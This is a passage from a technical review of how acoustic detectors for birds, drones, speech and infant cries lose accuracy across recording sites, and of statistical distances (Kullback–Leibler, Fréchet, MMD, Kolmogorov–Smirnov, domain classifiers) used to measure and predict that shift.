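PCEN(t, f) = (E(t, f) / (ε + M(t, f))^α + δ)^r − δ^r

where M is a moving average of the energy in that band over about 60 milliseconds, and the other symbols are constants. They set α to 0.8. If steady insect noise becomes 10 dB louder, E rises by 10 dB and the divisor by 8 dB, so the ratio rises by only 2 dB. A call starts too suddenly for the moving average to keep up, so it still stands out.

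With PCEN, the detection rate at some recorders was above 70% from 10 p.m. onwards, while the original network didn't reach that level until 2 a.m. This version was also trained on pitch-shifted and time-stretched copies of the calls, but those contributed less than PCEN when the researchers removed each in turn. PCEN adds no dusk recordings to the training set, so a shortage of dusk calls cannot by itself explain the poor results early in the night. The shortage may still have mattered in combination with the noise. PCEN could have made dusk clips look more like dawn clips, which would have let the network apply what it had learned from the plentiful dawn calls.

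PCEN did not eliminate the differences between locations. Around 2 a.m., the median detection rate for warblers and sparrows was about 60%, but at one recorder it was 30%. All six recorders used identical hardware, so differences in equipment did not cause the gap.

The second remedy, context adaptation, gives the network a summary of the sound levels in each band over 30 minutes. A small additional network learns to raise or lower the threshold based on this summary, which is a learned version of the second input in the one-band example. Context adaptation narrowed the differences between recorders when combined with PCEN, but brought no consistent benefit with the ordinary log-mel spectrogram.

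Together, the two remedies and the altered copies of calls raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 56% or 61% to 72% or 76%, depending on which of the paper's figures you use. The improvement is substantial either way, but the network still missed many calls.

### From aimed microphones to unattended recorders

Most bird detectors learn from recordings that people made by pointing a microphone at one bird, and then work on recordings from unattended devices. Hamer, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *BIRB*, measured what this change costs by testing the same networks on both kinds of recording. For each species, they averaged the embeddings of up to 16 example clips and ranked all other clips by their similarity to that average. These are the AUC values, averaged over species, for their best network on the aimed recordings:

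| Region | Aimed recordings | Unattended recordings |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Hawaii | 0.93 | 0.77 |

For Hawaii, the network therefore ranked a clip with the species below a clip without it 7% of the time in the aimed recordings and 23% of the time in the unattended ones. A larger version of the network did no better. Its score for Hawaii fell from 0.91 to 0.73.

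The mix of species also differs between the two kinds of recording. To test how much this matters, Hamer and colleagues selected aimed recordings so that each species was as common as in unattended recordings from Pennsylvania. This lowered the scores less than switching to the Pennsylvania recordings did. They attribute the larger effect to covariate shift, but it includes every other difference between the two kinds of recording. They found no loss for the chestnut-sided warbler, however, and for the scarlet tanager the mix of species mattered more.

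Hamer and colleagues had no reference model trained on unattended recordings, so the tables do not show how much of the loss better training could recover. Some of the loss may remain even with better training, because a faint bird singing behind three others is harder for any detector to identify.

Results differ widely between places even when every test uses unattended recordings. In BirdSet, Rauch and colleagues trained one network on aimed recordings of nearly 10,000 species. Its AUC was 0.93 in New York State, 0.79 in Hawaii and 0.72 in Peru. They attribute the low scores in Hawaii and Peru to overlapping songs and to local background noise that is poorly represented in the training recordings. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) still describes generalisation to unattended recordings as challenging, and *Perch 2.0* (2025) used unattended recordings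 to choose between versions of a large bird-sound network.

Detectors can suffer a large loss in performance even when the type of microphone stays the same. In *MAST*, Xu, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors to draw boxes around animal sounds in spectrograms, using unattended recordings from the rainforest of East Kalimantan, Indonesia. The labelled training recordings came from one site on one day. They then tested the detectors on other clips from that day and on clips from different days at the same site.

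| Detector | F1, same day | F1, other days | Precision, same day and other days | Detection rate, same day and other days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 0.79 | 0.17 | 97%, 51% | 66%, 10% |
| YOLO26 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 87%, 95% | 33%, 9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.72 | 0.07 | 68%, 4% | 84%, 25% |
| AudioMAE | 0.78 | 0.33 | 95%, 82% | 69%, 21% |
| MAST | 0.79 | 0.43 | 95%, 78% | 70%, 30% |

The same change of days caused opposite kinds of errors in the detectors. YOLO26 produced almost no detections, though nearly all of them were correct, while Faster R-CNN produced so many boxes that 96% were wrong. Part of the performance loss may therefore come from thresholds that no longer suited the recordings, but F1 at a single threshold does not show how much.

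FCOS, AudioMAE and MAST have almost the same score on the training day, but on other days their scores range from 0.17 to 0.43. They differ in their pre-training data, which was general sounds for AudioMAE and hundreds of hours of unlabelled rainforest recordings for MAST. As with Derrida and colleagues' four training conditions, the difference in performance on other days could not be predicted from the in-domain scores.

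Narrow training data and an easy in-domain test probably account for part of these losses, since clips from one day share much of their background. The calling animals also changed from day to day, so noise was not the only difference.

### Drones in unfamiliar settings

A drone detector at an airport or a public event must raise few false alarms. In *Improving Acoustic Drone Detection Generalization Through Pretraining and Data Augmentation*, Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026) therefore set the threshold to give 1% false alarms on familiar background sound and kept it fixed in every other test. Each clip lasted one second. The table shows the detection rates of three versions of their network. The first was trained only on drone and background recordings. The second was first pre-trained on a large collection of general sounds. The third was pre-trained in the same way, and its training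 also included recordings altered with added noise, simulated microphones and other changes.

| Test recordings | Drone data only | Pre-trained | Pre-trained, with altered recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar equipment and drones | 86.0% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| New campaign, same microphones | 81.6% | 89.2% | 88.3% |
| Unfamiliar settings, average of five datasets | 70.1% | 78.3% | 82.5% |

Performance in unfamiliar settings drops by an average of about 16 points for the first version and 10 for the third, but the differences between datasets are much larger. On two of the five datasets, every version found more than 98% of the drone clips. On the hardest, the first version found 16.6% and the third found 66.2%. That dataset includes sound from the web, and Reuter and colleagues suspect that codecs are partly responsible, which would fit the large effect of the LPC10 codec on language identification.

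Distance could also explain some of these differences. Even with familiar microphones, the third version's detection rate fell from 99% within 50 metres to 52% between 100 and 150 metres, and to 3% between 150 and 200 metres. A detector would score low on a dataset of distant drones even without a change of domain, and there was no reference model to correct for this.

The false-alarm rate stayed lower than the one-band example might suggest. On 17,506 clips of road traffic, it was between 0.8% and 1.1% for all versions. One likely reason is that the software scales every clip to the same overall level, so a louder site does not by itself raise the scores. On a more varied collection of everyday sounds, the rate was about 2%. But the third version had rates of 17% on washing machines, 16% on chainsaws and 14% on insects, all of which can hum steadily like a drone. At a site with many insects,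 the 2% average would greatly understate the false-alarm rate.

*Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov, 2026) tested drone detectors under harsher conditions. The training recordings came from field tests away from the fighting in Ukraine, and the final test recordings came from combat zones, in a new season and at new locations. A baseline network reached an F1 score of 55.4%, and the improved system, which uses PCEN and recordings from a second type of microphone, reached 78.6%. These scores are not comparable with the detection rates above, because F1 also depends on false alarms and on how common drones are in the test.

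They also compared embeddings of winter and spring recordings. The drone clips from the two seasons overlapped almost completely, while the background noise formed clearly separate groups. This fits Lostanlen and colleagues' premise that the background changes more than the wanted sound, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because a network trained to recognise drones learns to ignore differences between them.

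## Measuring the distance between two acoustic environments

An engineer who moves a detector to a new harbour rarely has labelled calls from there, but can record the background in an afternoon. Comparing those recordings with the training data requires no labels and gives a distance, a single number for how much the two places differ. The engineer has to choose which features to compute from each clip and which formula to compare them with. Either choice can hide differences that affect the detector's performance or exaggerate differences that have little effect on it.

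### Choosing the features

The simplest features are the average levels in a few frequency bands. They are easy to interpret, but averaging removes the timing, so a minute of steady rain can look the same as a minute with one loud lorry. A wide band can also hide a faint hum at a single frequency, even though the hum may trigger a detector that learned to associate it with calls.

Ecologists have designed acoustic indices, formulas that condense a recording into one number meant to reflect the animal life in it. One common ingredient is the entropy of the spectrum,

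H = −Σ p(k) · ln p(k), summed over the frequency bands k,

where p(k) is the share of the total power in band k. Entropy is highest when the power is spread evenly. If the noise rises by 6 dB at every frequency, all the shares stay the same and so does the entropy. In the one-band example, the same 6 dB raised the false-alarm rate from 4.8% to 63%. Simple indices can still register other changes, such as the one from aimed to unattended recordings, according to work by Perry and colleagues that Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite in *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites*.

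Embeddings capture far more detail, but it is harder to know which details. *Beyond task performance* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear what different networks for animal sounds encode. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (Jeong, 2026) tested this for general audio networks by altering 2,620 recordings of speech and 2,000 everyday sounds and measuring how far the embeddings moved. Some alterations degraded the sound with white noise, filtering or reverberation, and others reversed it or shuffled short pieces of it. Each network's scores below are on a logarithmic scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (the largest movement any alteration caused in that network).

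| Network | What it was trained to do | Degraded sound | Reordered sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | Fill in hidden parts of a spectrogram | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| EnCodec | Compress audio | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | Represent speech, without labels | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| VGGish | Classify sounds | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| CLAP | Match sounds with text | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Whisper | Transcribe speech | 0.15 | 0.50 |

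An engineer who used Whisper to compare two harbours could easily miss differences in their noise, because a network trained to transcribe speech learns to ignore noise. Jeong also scaled all clips to the same loudness, so none of these results could show a difference in level alone.

The content of the recordings affects the distance too. In *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023) used VGGish to measure how far each clip in a music collection lay from the collection as a whole, and four of the five farthest clips were bagpipe music. The distance between recordings from two forests may likewise reflect which birds sing there, so clips without calls are better for comparing noise.

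A detector's own embedding is arguably the best space to measure distance in for predicting how that detector will behave. If a new background doesn't move the embedding, it doesn't change the detector's scores. But the distance depends on the detector as much as on the two environments, so another detector may give a different value.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence and Bhattacharyya distance

The noise-only clips from the one-band example are a convenient test of the formulas. Their levels follow N(40, 3²) at the old site and N(46, 3²) at the new one.

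The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q is

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) · ln[p(x)/q(x)] dx.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from q, the old site's distribution, to p, the new site's, is the average over clips from p of the logarithm of how many times as probable each clip is under p as under q. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, it equals (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²). Here the means differ by 6 and σ is 3, so the divergence is 36/18 = 2. A typical clip from the new site is therefore about e² ≈ 7 times as probable under p as under q.

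The divergence depends on the direction of the comparison. If the levels at the new site had a standard deviation of 6 dB, the divergence would be 2.8 from new to old but only 0.8 from old to new, because the new site would produce many clips that almost never occur at the old one, while most old clips would be ordinary at the new site. If some clips at the new site could never occur at the old one, the divergence from new to old would be infinite.

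The Bhattacharyya distance measures the overlap of the two densities and is the same in both directions:

D_B = −ln ∫ √(p(x) · q(x)) dx.

For two normal distributions with equal standard deviations, the Bhattacharyya distance is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(8σ²). If the means are 6 apart and the standard deviation is 3, the distance is 36/72 = 0.5, which corresponds to an overlap of e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. In general, the distance is infinite only when two distributions do not overlap anywhere.

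Both formulas require the probability densities, which are unknown for spectrograms and for embeddings with hundreds of dimensions. Researchers usually assume that the distributions are normal and estimate their means and covariance matrices. A covariance matrix lists the variance of each feature and how strongly each pair of features varies together.

### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance uses only the means μ and the covariance matrices Σ:

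F² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With one feature, this is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². The example gives 36 + 0 = 36, or 6 dB after taking the square root. Developers of programs that generate sound use this distance to compare synthetic clips with real ones, and papers differ on whether the name refers to F or F².

The Fréchet distance depends on the units of measurement. In bels (tens of decibels), the same two sites have an F² of 0.36, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence is still 2. Embeddings have no common unit, so Fréchet distances from different networks cannot be compared. At an SNR of −5 dB, Jeong measured a distance of 148.8 between clean and noisy clips with EnCodec, but the values with CLAP barely reached 1.

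The formula also doesn't measure differences in the shape of the distributions. Suppose the background at a ferry terminal is 37 dB half the time and 43 dB the other half. Its mean is 40 dB and its standard deviation is 3 dB, the same as at the old site, so the Fréchet distance between the two is zero. *KAD* (Chung, Eu and colleagues, 2025) shows that real embeddings can be far from normally distributed, so this problem can arise in practice.

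### Maximum mean discrepancy

Chung and colleagues prefer the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares pairs of clips and doesn't assume a particular distribution. A function called a kernel rates the similarity of two clips, usually

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2s²)),

which is 1 for identical clips and approaches 0 for distant ones. If x and x′ are random clips from one site and y and y′ are random clips from the other, then

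MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

When the two sites have the same distribution, clips from different sites are on average as similar as clips from the same site, and MMD is zero. With this kernel, MMD is zero only when the distributions are the same, so it would distinguish the ferry terminal from the old site.

The bandwidth s sets how far apart two clips can be and still count as similar, so MMD² for the same pair of sites changes with s. A common choice is the median distance between clips at the reference site, which is 2.9 dB in the example and gives an MMD² of 0.56. With a bandwidth of 30 dB, all the clips count as similar and MMD² drops to 0.04. With 0.3 dB, hardly any two clips count as similar and MMD² is 0.09.

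Chung and colleagues found that MMD agreed better than the Fréchet distance with listeners' ratings of generated sound, but *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (2025) found the opposite with embeddings from audio codecs. Neither result shows which formula better predicts how a detector will respond to the difference in noise between two sites.

### Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

For a single feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

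Z = max over z of |F₁(z) − F₂(z)|,

where F(z) is the share of clips at or below z. In the example the gap is largest at 43 dB, which 84% of the old site's noise-only clips and 16% of the new site's fall below, so Z = 0.68. The statistic has no bandwidth to set and assumes no shape for the distributions.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares two datasets with K features by applying the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each feature separately. Each test measures the largest gap between the feature's two cumulative distributions and gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two distributions were identical. Because one of many tests is likely to give a low p-value by chance, the paper reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K, a threshold known as the Bonferroni correction. The procedure misses changes in how the features vary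 together if each feature's own distribution stays the same.

### Domain classifiers

A domain classifier measures the distance between two sites by predicting which one each clip came from. An engineer labels every clip with its site, trains the classifier on some of the clips, and tests it on the rest. If it does no better than chance, it has detected no difference between the sites.

The theory behind this uses a divergence that Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) explain in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, where they use it to train networks that hide the domain. For a set H of possible yes-or-no classifiers, the divergence is

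d = 2 · max over h in H of |P_old(h = 1) − P_new(h = 1)|.

Finding the exact maximum is usually too hard, so researchers train one classifier and use its error rate ε on held-out clips to compute the proxy A-distance:

d_A = 2(1 − 2ε).

The distance d_A is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it separates the two environments perfectly. In the example, the best classifier assigns every clip above 43 dB to the new site. It is wrong 16% of the time, so d_A = 2(1 − 2 × 0.16) ≈ 1.4. This is twice the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is always the case when the best classifier is a single threshold on one feature.

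These figures assume equal numbers of clips from both sites. With unequal numbers, ε should be the average of the two sites' error rates, as in balanced accuracy.

A trained classifier gives a lower limit for the difference between two environments, because a better classifier might find more. It also responds to differences that don't affect the detector. For example, it would easily identify a recorder that captures nothing above 11,000 Hz, so the distance would be 2 even for a whale detector that uses only frequencies below 300 Hz.

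### How the formulas respond to different changes

The table compares the 6 dB rise in the example with two other cases. In one, the levels have a standard deviation of only 1 dB at both sites. In the other, the mean stays at 40 dB but the standard deviation doubles from 3 to 6 dB, as it might with intermittent traffic.

| Measure | 6 dB louder | 6 dB louder, steadier noise | Same mean, more variable noise |
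|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler, new to old | 2.0 | 18 | 0.81 |
| Bhattacharyya | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.11 |
| Fréchet, squared | 36 | 36 | 9 |
| MMD², with median bandwidth | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.09 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Best domain classifier | 84% | 99.9% | 66% |
| Proxy A-distance | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.65 |

The Fréchet distance is the same for the two louder sites because it measures how far the noise shifted, whereas the other formulas measure how far it shifted relative to its usual variation. Which is more useful depends on the detector. If the detector has a fixed threshold far above the noise at both sites, even a large shift relative to the variation may be harmless.

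The domain classifier's score is already close to its maximum for the steadier noise. Raising the level by 12 dB instead of 6 would barely change it, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence would rise from 18 to 72. Proxy A-distances near 2 are therefore little help in ranking sites that are all very different from the old one.

For the more variable noise, the best classifier assigns a clip to the new site if its level is more than about 4 dB above or below the mean. A classifier with a single threshold would be right only 58% of the time. A linear classifier on an embedding can miss a change in spread for the same reason.

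### Too few clips and too many dimensions

All these values assume that the distributions are known. With a limited number of clips, the Fréchet distance tends to come out too large, because the chance differences between two samples are squared and never cancel. For two samples of N clips from the same distribution of d independent features, each with variance 1, the squared distance averages roughly

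[2d + d(d + 1)/2] / N

when N is much larger than d. For the 128 numbers of a VGGish embedding and 10,000 clips per sample, that is about 0.85. A real shift of one standard deviation in one feature would add only 1. With 1,000 clips per sample, two sets of recordings from the same site would seem roughly ten times as far apart as with 10,000.

Gui and colleagues found that this bias shrinks at different rates for different embeddings and test sets, so using the same number of clips everywhere does not fully remove it. They compute the distance for several sample sizes, fit a line and extrapolate to an unlimited sample.

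An unbiased estimate of MMD² leaves out the comparison of each clip with itself:

MMD² ≈ Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/(n(n − 1)) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)/(m(m − 1)) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)/(nm),

where n and m are the numbers of clips and the first two sums run over pairs with i ≠ j. It is right on average, but *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) points out that it can be negative and is still noisy when there are few clips. In the one-band example, with 50 clips from each of two identical sites, the estimates would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.016. A real difference of 1 dB gives an MMD² of 0.021, so it would often be lost in the scatter. The tutorial recommends asking which network, which reference recordings and how many clips a published distance is based on before trusting it.

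Some distances between environments can't be calculated when the embeddings have more dimensions than there are clips. Gong and colleagues studied mosquito recordings with Perch 2.0 embeddings, which contain 1,536 numbers, and one of their five recording conditions had only 200 clips. A covariance matrix estimated from those 200 clips has zero variance in at least 1,337 directions, so the Kullback–Leibler formula for normal distributions requires dividing by zero. Adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the constant.

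Domain classifiers have a similar problem. A linear classifier can almost always separate 400 points in 1,536 dimensions perfectly, even if the site labels are random. Testing the classifier on held-out clips reveals this, but only if those clips come from different recordings than the training clips.

### Why a significant test is not a large shift

A hypothesis test assesses whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution, and its result depends on the number of clips as well as the size of the difference. With five clips from each site, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is significant at 5% only if the two sets of levels do not overlap. At a difference of 6 dB this happens a little over a third of the time, so the test would usually miss a change that ruins the detector. With 10,000 clips from each site, a difference of 0.2 dB typically gives a p-value of about 0.002, although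 it would raise the detector's false-alarm rate only from 4.8% to 5.5%.

Rabanser and colleagues measured how sample size affects the detection of shifts by altering two collections of small images in many ways, some barely visible. They used the same kinds and strengths of alteration at every sample size. Their best method, which tests the outputs of an ordinary image classifier, detected 19% of the shifts from 10 new images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. A domain classifier detected 1%, 21% and 67% of them at those sample sizes.

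They also found statistically significant shifts that did no harm. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The p-value was 2.7 · 10⁻¹⁰, but they judged the difference harmless. With another collection, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one side and tested it on photographs of the same objects from the other. The statistical test clearly detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer.

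Most tests assume independent samples, but audio clips recorded close together are not independent. Ten thousand clips from one night share the same weather and insects, so they provide much less information about a site than 10,000 clips from a whole year, and two nights at one site can differ significantly. Computing the same distance between different nights at the old site gives a useful baseline. Near Ithaca, where the insects went quiet during the evening, dusk and midnight recordings from one recorder could differ more than recordings from two recorders at the same hour.

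### Background noise in speech

Berkowitz's *Distribution Shift and Audio Data* describes statistical tests for shift between acoustic environments that IQT Labs ran on VOiCES, a collection of speech played in rooms with various background sounds. Wav2Vec and TRILL, two networks trained on unlabelled speech, turned each recording into a series of vectors. The software condensed each series into one vector, for instance by averaging, and compared 50 recordings without added background with 50 from each noise condition. All conditions used the same original speech, so neither the speakers nor the words could explain a difference. Some p-values were too small to show on the chart. IQT Labs also compared two sets without added background to check for false alarms.

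The result shows that 50 recordings can be enough to detect background noise, but a p-value doesn't measure how much noise there is or how many words a speech recogniser would get wrong. Berkowitz himself suggests that a classical estimate of the SNR may work better for this purpose.

In *E-BATS*, Dong, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) measured the shift by averaging the embeddings from the early layers of a speech-recognition network over each utterance, then splitting the squared Fréchet distance from the source speech into its mean and covariance parts. As white noise grew stronger, the mean part rose from 0.017 to 0.042, while the covariance part rose only from 0.003 to 0.004. They also compared speech recorded in four noisy places with artificial mixtures of speech and noise from the same kinds of place.

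| Place | Mean part, real | Covariance part, real | Mean part, simulated | Covariance part, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| Bus | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Pedestrian area | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Street | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.003 |

In every case, noise moved the centre of the embeddings much more than it changed their spread. The paper's text gives the mean part as up to 7.8 times the covariance part, but its detailed results include a ratio of 10.5. Both ratios are imprecise because the covariance parts have only one significant digit. Limited samples may also have biased the covariance parts upward, which would explain why they hardly vary and would mean the true ratios are higher.

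Differences in speakers and texts probably account for little of the shift. For recordings that differed mainly in speaking style, the mean part was only 0.004. Dong and colleagues use the results to justify correcting embeddings by adding a single vector, but the average can shift without every utterance moving the same way. They also note that noise varies too much over time for one fixed correction.

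The artificial mixtures were closer to the source speech than the real recordings were in all four places, and on the bus the mean part of the distance was about a third as large as for the real recordings. Simulated noise may therefore understate a real change of environment, perhaps because people on a real bus raise their voices.

### A classifier that identifies the hospital

In a study of newborn babies' cries, whether recordings from two hospitals looked different depended on the features compared. Onu, Sheetha and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Domain-Invariant Classifiers for Infant Cry Sounds*, wanted to detect signs of neurological injury from cries recorded in Brazil, Canada and Nigeria. They trained a simple network to identify the hospital where a cry was recorded, and it did so accurately. But the pitch of the cries had nearly the same distribution at the two hospitals they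 compared.

A distance between the two hospitals based on pitch would have been close to zero, while one based on the domain classifier would have been large. The injury detector's performance did fall at the second hospital. A larger network trained on some of the first hospital's 406 patients had an AUC of 0.80 on other patients from that hospital and 0.72 at the second. Networks trained with data from the second hospital did better there, so the drop was not simply due to harder recordings.

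Onu and colleagues suspect background noise or room acoustics, since the pitch was so similar. The evidence for noise is weak. When they mixed noise from the second hospital into the training recordings, the AUC there rose only from 0.723 to 0.729, well within the uncertainty. Their best method, which trains the network to make the hospitals indistinguishable, reached 0.775. Room acoustics, microphones or other properties of the cries may matter more. A hospital classifier might also rely on a difference in how many of the babies were ill.

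### Drone recordings from two microphones

Vilhurin and colleagues applied several measures to their drone recordings from Ukraine and examined the embeddings of a baseline network and of their improved detector. The recordings came from two types of microphone, one on communication towers, 10 to 40 metres up, and the other about a metre above the ground near the front line.

One measure was the silhouette, which compares a clip's average distance a to its own group with its average distance b to the other group:

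silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

It is near 0 when the groups overlap and near 1 when they are compact and far apart. Another was the share of a clip's ten nearest neighbours that belong to its own group. These are the results for the baseline and for the improved detector with PCEN:

| Groups compared | Silhouette, baseline | Silhouette, improved | Neighbours in own group, baseline | Neighbours in own group, improved |
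|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, tower and ground microphones | 0.13 | 0.17 | 97.6% | 96.1% |
| Noise at ground microphones, winter and spring | 0.39 | 0.26 | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Drones, winter and spring | 0.01 | 0.00 | 74.6% | 70.9% |

The neighbour shares overstate the difference between seasons because the groups differ in size. With 343 winter and 2,549 spring noise clips from the ground microphones, random mixing would give about 79% same-season neighbours. The clips are also nine-second pieces of longer recordings, so a clip's nearest neighbours may come from the same few minutes. Even so, the silhouettes fit the earlier finding that the noise changed more between seasons than the drones did.

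Vilhurin and colleagues also trained domain classifiers to tell which microphone had recorded a noise clip. On the spring recordings, a classifier built like the baseline had an AUC of 0.97, and one built like the improved detector had 0.69. The 0.97 is the better measure of how different the recordings are, since the better classifier finds more of the difference. Vilhurin and colleagues take the lower AUC as a sign that the improved method makes the microphones look more alike. But the improved detector's embeddings separated the microphones about as well as the baseline's, and its training method mixes in noise from both microphones, which could make the classifier worse at telling them apart.

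They still expected the difference between the microphones to have little effect on detection, because both groups of noise clips were far from the drone clips in the embedding. This is reasonable, since two kinds of noise can be far apart and both get low scores. Their results do not test it directly, because the main comparison also changed the season and the locations. From winter to spring, the improved detector's precision fell from 98% to 84%. Its detection rate fell from 96% to 74%, even though the drone clips from the two seasons were almost no distance apart as measured by the silhouette.

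## Whether distance predicts the loss in performance

An engineer might use the distance between the noise in two harbours to predict how many more calls a detector will miss or how many more false alarms it will raise. This works only if errors reliably increase with distance from the training data. The best evidence that they do comes from speech recognition.

### Spoken digits in babble and factory noise

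De Wet, de Veth and colleagues (2002), in *Accumulated kullback divergence for analysis of ASR performance*, trained a recogniser on 16,582 digits read over Dutch telephone lines. The recogniser described each short frame of sound by 26 features: the energy, 12 coefficients for the shape of the spectrum, and the rates of change of these 13 numbers. It divided words into speech sounds and each speech sound into three states, and learned a separate distribution of the features for each state.

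They then tested it on 8,300 other digits, either clean or mixed with babble or factory noise at an SNR of 10 dB. To measure the distance, they compared the training distribution p of each feature in each state with the distribution q in the test speech, using

K = ∫ [p(x) − q(x)] · ln[p(x)/q(x)] dx,

and added up the results. K is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions, so for the noise-only clips of the one-band example it would be 2 + 2 = 4.

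On clean speech, the total divergence was 267 and the word error rate was 3.6%. Both rose sharply in noise. De Wet and colleagues then took the noisy speech and replaced one feature at a time, and its rate of change, with the values from the clean version of the same recording. They did this for the energy and the first spectral coefficient, which had the largest divergence, and for comparison with the seventh coefficient, which the noise had hardly affected.

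| Features restored | Divergence, babble | Word errors, babble | Divergence, factory | Word errors, factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 654 | 28.4% | 769 | 31.6% |
| First coefficient | 528 | 19.5% | 643 | 22.1% |
| Energy | 498 | 18.5% | 573 | 20.5% |
| Energy and first coefficient | 376 | 12.3% | 458 | 13.3% |
| Seventh coefficient | 649 | 27.1% | 757 | 29.7% |

Across all these conditions, the correlation between divergence and word error rate was 0.98. The repairs are better evidence than the correlation because each changed only one thing, and errors fell most where divergence had been largest.

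However, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Apart from clean speech, all the conditions come from two noises at a single SNR. The divergence also depends on the recogniser's output, which determines the state each frame is assigned to. When the recogniser mistakes one digit for another, it assigns frames to the wrong states, so its errors affect the distance that is meant to predict them. De Wet and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two measures closely related.

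Even under these favourable conditions, the forecast can be wrong by several percentage points. Babble without repairs and factory noise with the first coefficient restored have nearly the same divergence, 654 and 643, but their error rates are 28.4% and 22.1%. The difference seems to be systematic, because a straight line fitted to the five babble results overestimates the error rate in factory noise. At the average divergence of the factory results, the line predicts 27%, but the actual average was 23%.

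The same reduction in divergence also lowers the error more for some features than for others. Restoring the seventh coefficient lowered the error by only one or two points, but it also reduced the divergence very little. Per unit of divergence removed, it lowered the error two to four times as much as restoring the energy or the first coefficient did.

### Noise level and noise type

Variani and Hermansky (2012), in *Estimating Classifier Performance in Unknown Noise*, tested many more conditions and needed neither labels nor an alignment. Their network gave a probability for each of 40 speech sounds in every frame. They took the logarithms of these probabilities and computed the mean μ and the matrix Σ of average products for clean training speech, then the same quantities for a stretch of test speech. The distance was

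d = √[(μ_test − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_test − μ)] + ln(|Σ|/|Σ_test|).

The first part measures how far the average output has moved, relative to its usual variation. The second compares the overall size of the two matrices, which changes when noise makes the network confuse speech sounds in new ways.

The test speech came in 29 versions, one clean and 28 that each had one of four noises added at an SNR between 0 and 30 dB. The distance correlated strongly with the share of speech sounds the network got wrong, both overall and for each noise. About four seconds of speech were enough to compute a stable distance, so a system could use it while running.

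Over a range of 30 dB, though, almost any quantity that grows with the noise will correlate with the errors. Variani and Hermansky did not compare their distance with a plain estimate of the SNR, so it is unclear how much the distance adds to what the SNR alone would predict. A harder test would be to use the distance to rank different noises at the same SNR.

Such a ranking would be useful, because detection can vary a lot between backgrounds at the same SNR. *Acoustic evaluation of a neural network* (2025) measured how often a network detected animal calls at each SNR in different kinds of background. For the same chance of detection as in average noise, a call needed an SNR about 3 dB higher in rain, 4 dB lower in light wind and 9 dB lower among the sounds of other animals. A call in rain would thus need an SNR about 12 dB higher than a call among other animals.

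*Do bioacoustic foundation models hear through the noise?* (2026) found that in underwater detection, the noise in the test recordings explained more of the variation in performance than the choice among large pre-trained networks. Performance was best when the training and test recordings had similar noise. This supports the basic idea that detectors do worse when test conditions differ more from training conditions, but only for noise level, the one factor the experiment varied.

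### Bird recordings from different places

Latifi Bidarouni and Abeßer (2024), in *Towards Domain Shift in Location-Mismatch Scenarios for Bird Activity Detection*, asked whether a distance can predict the drop in accuracy at a new location. They compared several distances on two collections of bird recordings and concluded that useful ones can be derived from how energy is spread across frequency bands. Their abstract gives no figure for how closely these distances followed the drop.

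Perry, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built on this approach using acoustic indices in *Studying domain shifts in bioacoustic recording style between focal and soundscape recordings*. For each of seven regions in BirdSet, they took 2,000 five-second clips from aimed microphones and 2,000 from unattended recorders, and computed five indices for every clip. Two of these, entropy and complexity, describe how the waveform correlates with delayed copies of itself. The acoustic complexity index measures changes in intensity from one frame to the next, the acoustic diversity index how evenly sound fills the frequency bands, and the bioacoustic index the energy in a frequency range typical of birdsong.

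All five indices differed significantly between the two kinds of recording in all seven regions. A classifier using only entropy and complexity identified the kind of recording 83% of the time on average.

A larger difference does not necessarily go with worse detection. The table shows Perry and colleagues' Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics for three regions alongside AUC values from the BirdSet study. The AUC values are for a network trained on aimed recordings and tested on unattended ones.

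| | New York State | Hawaii | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
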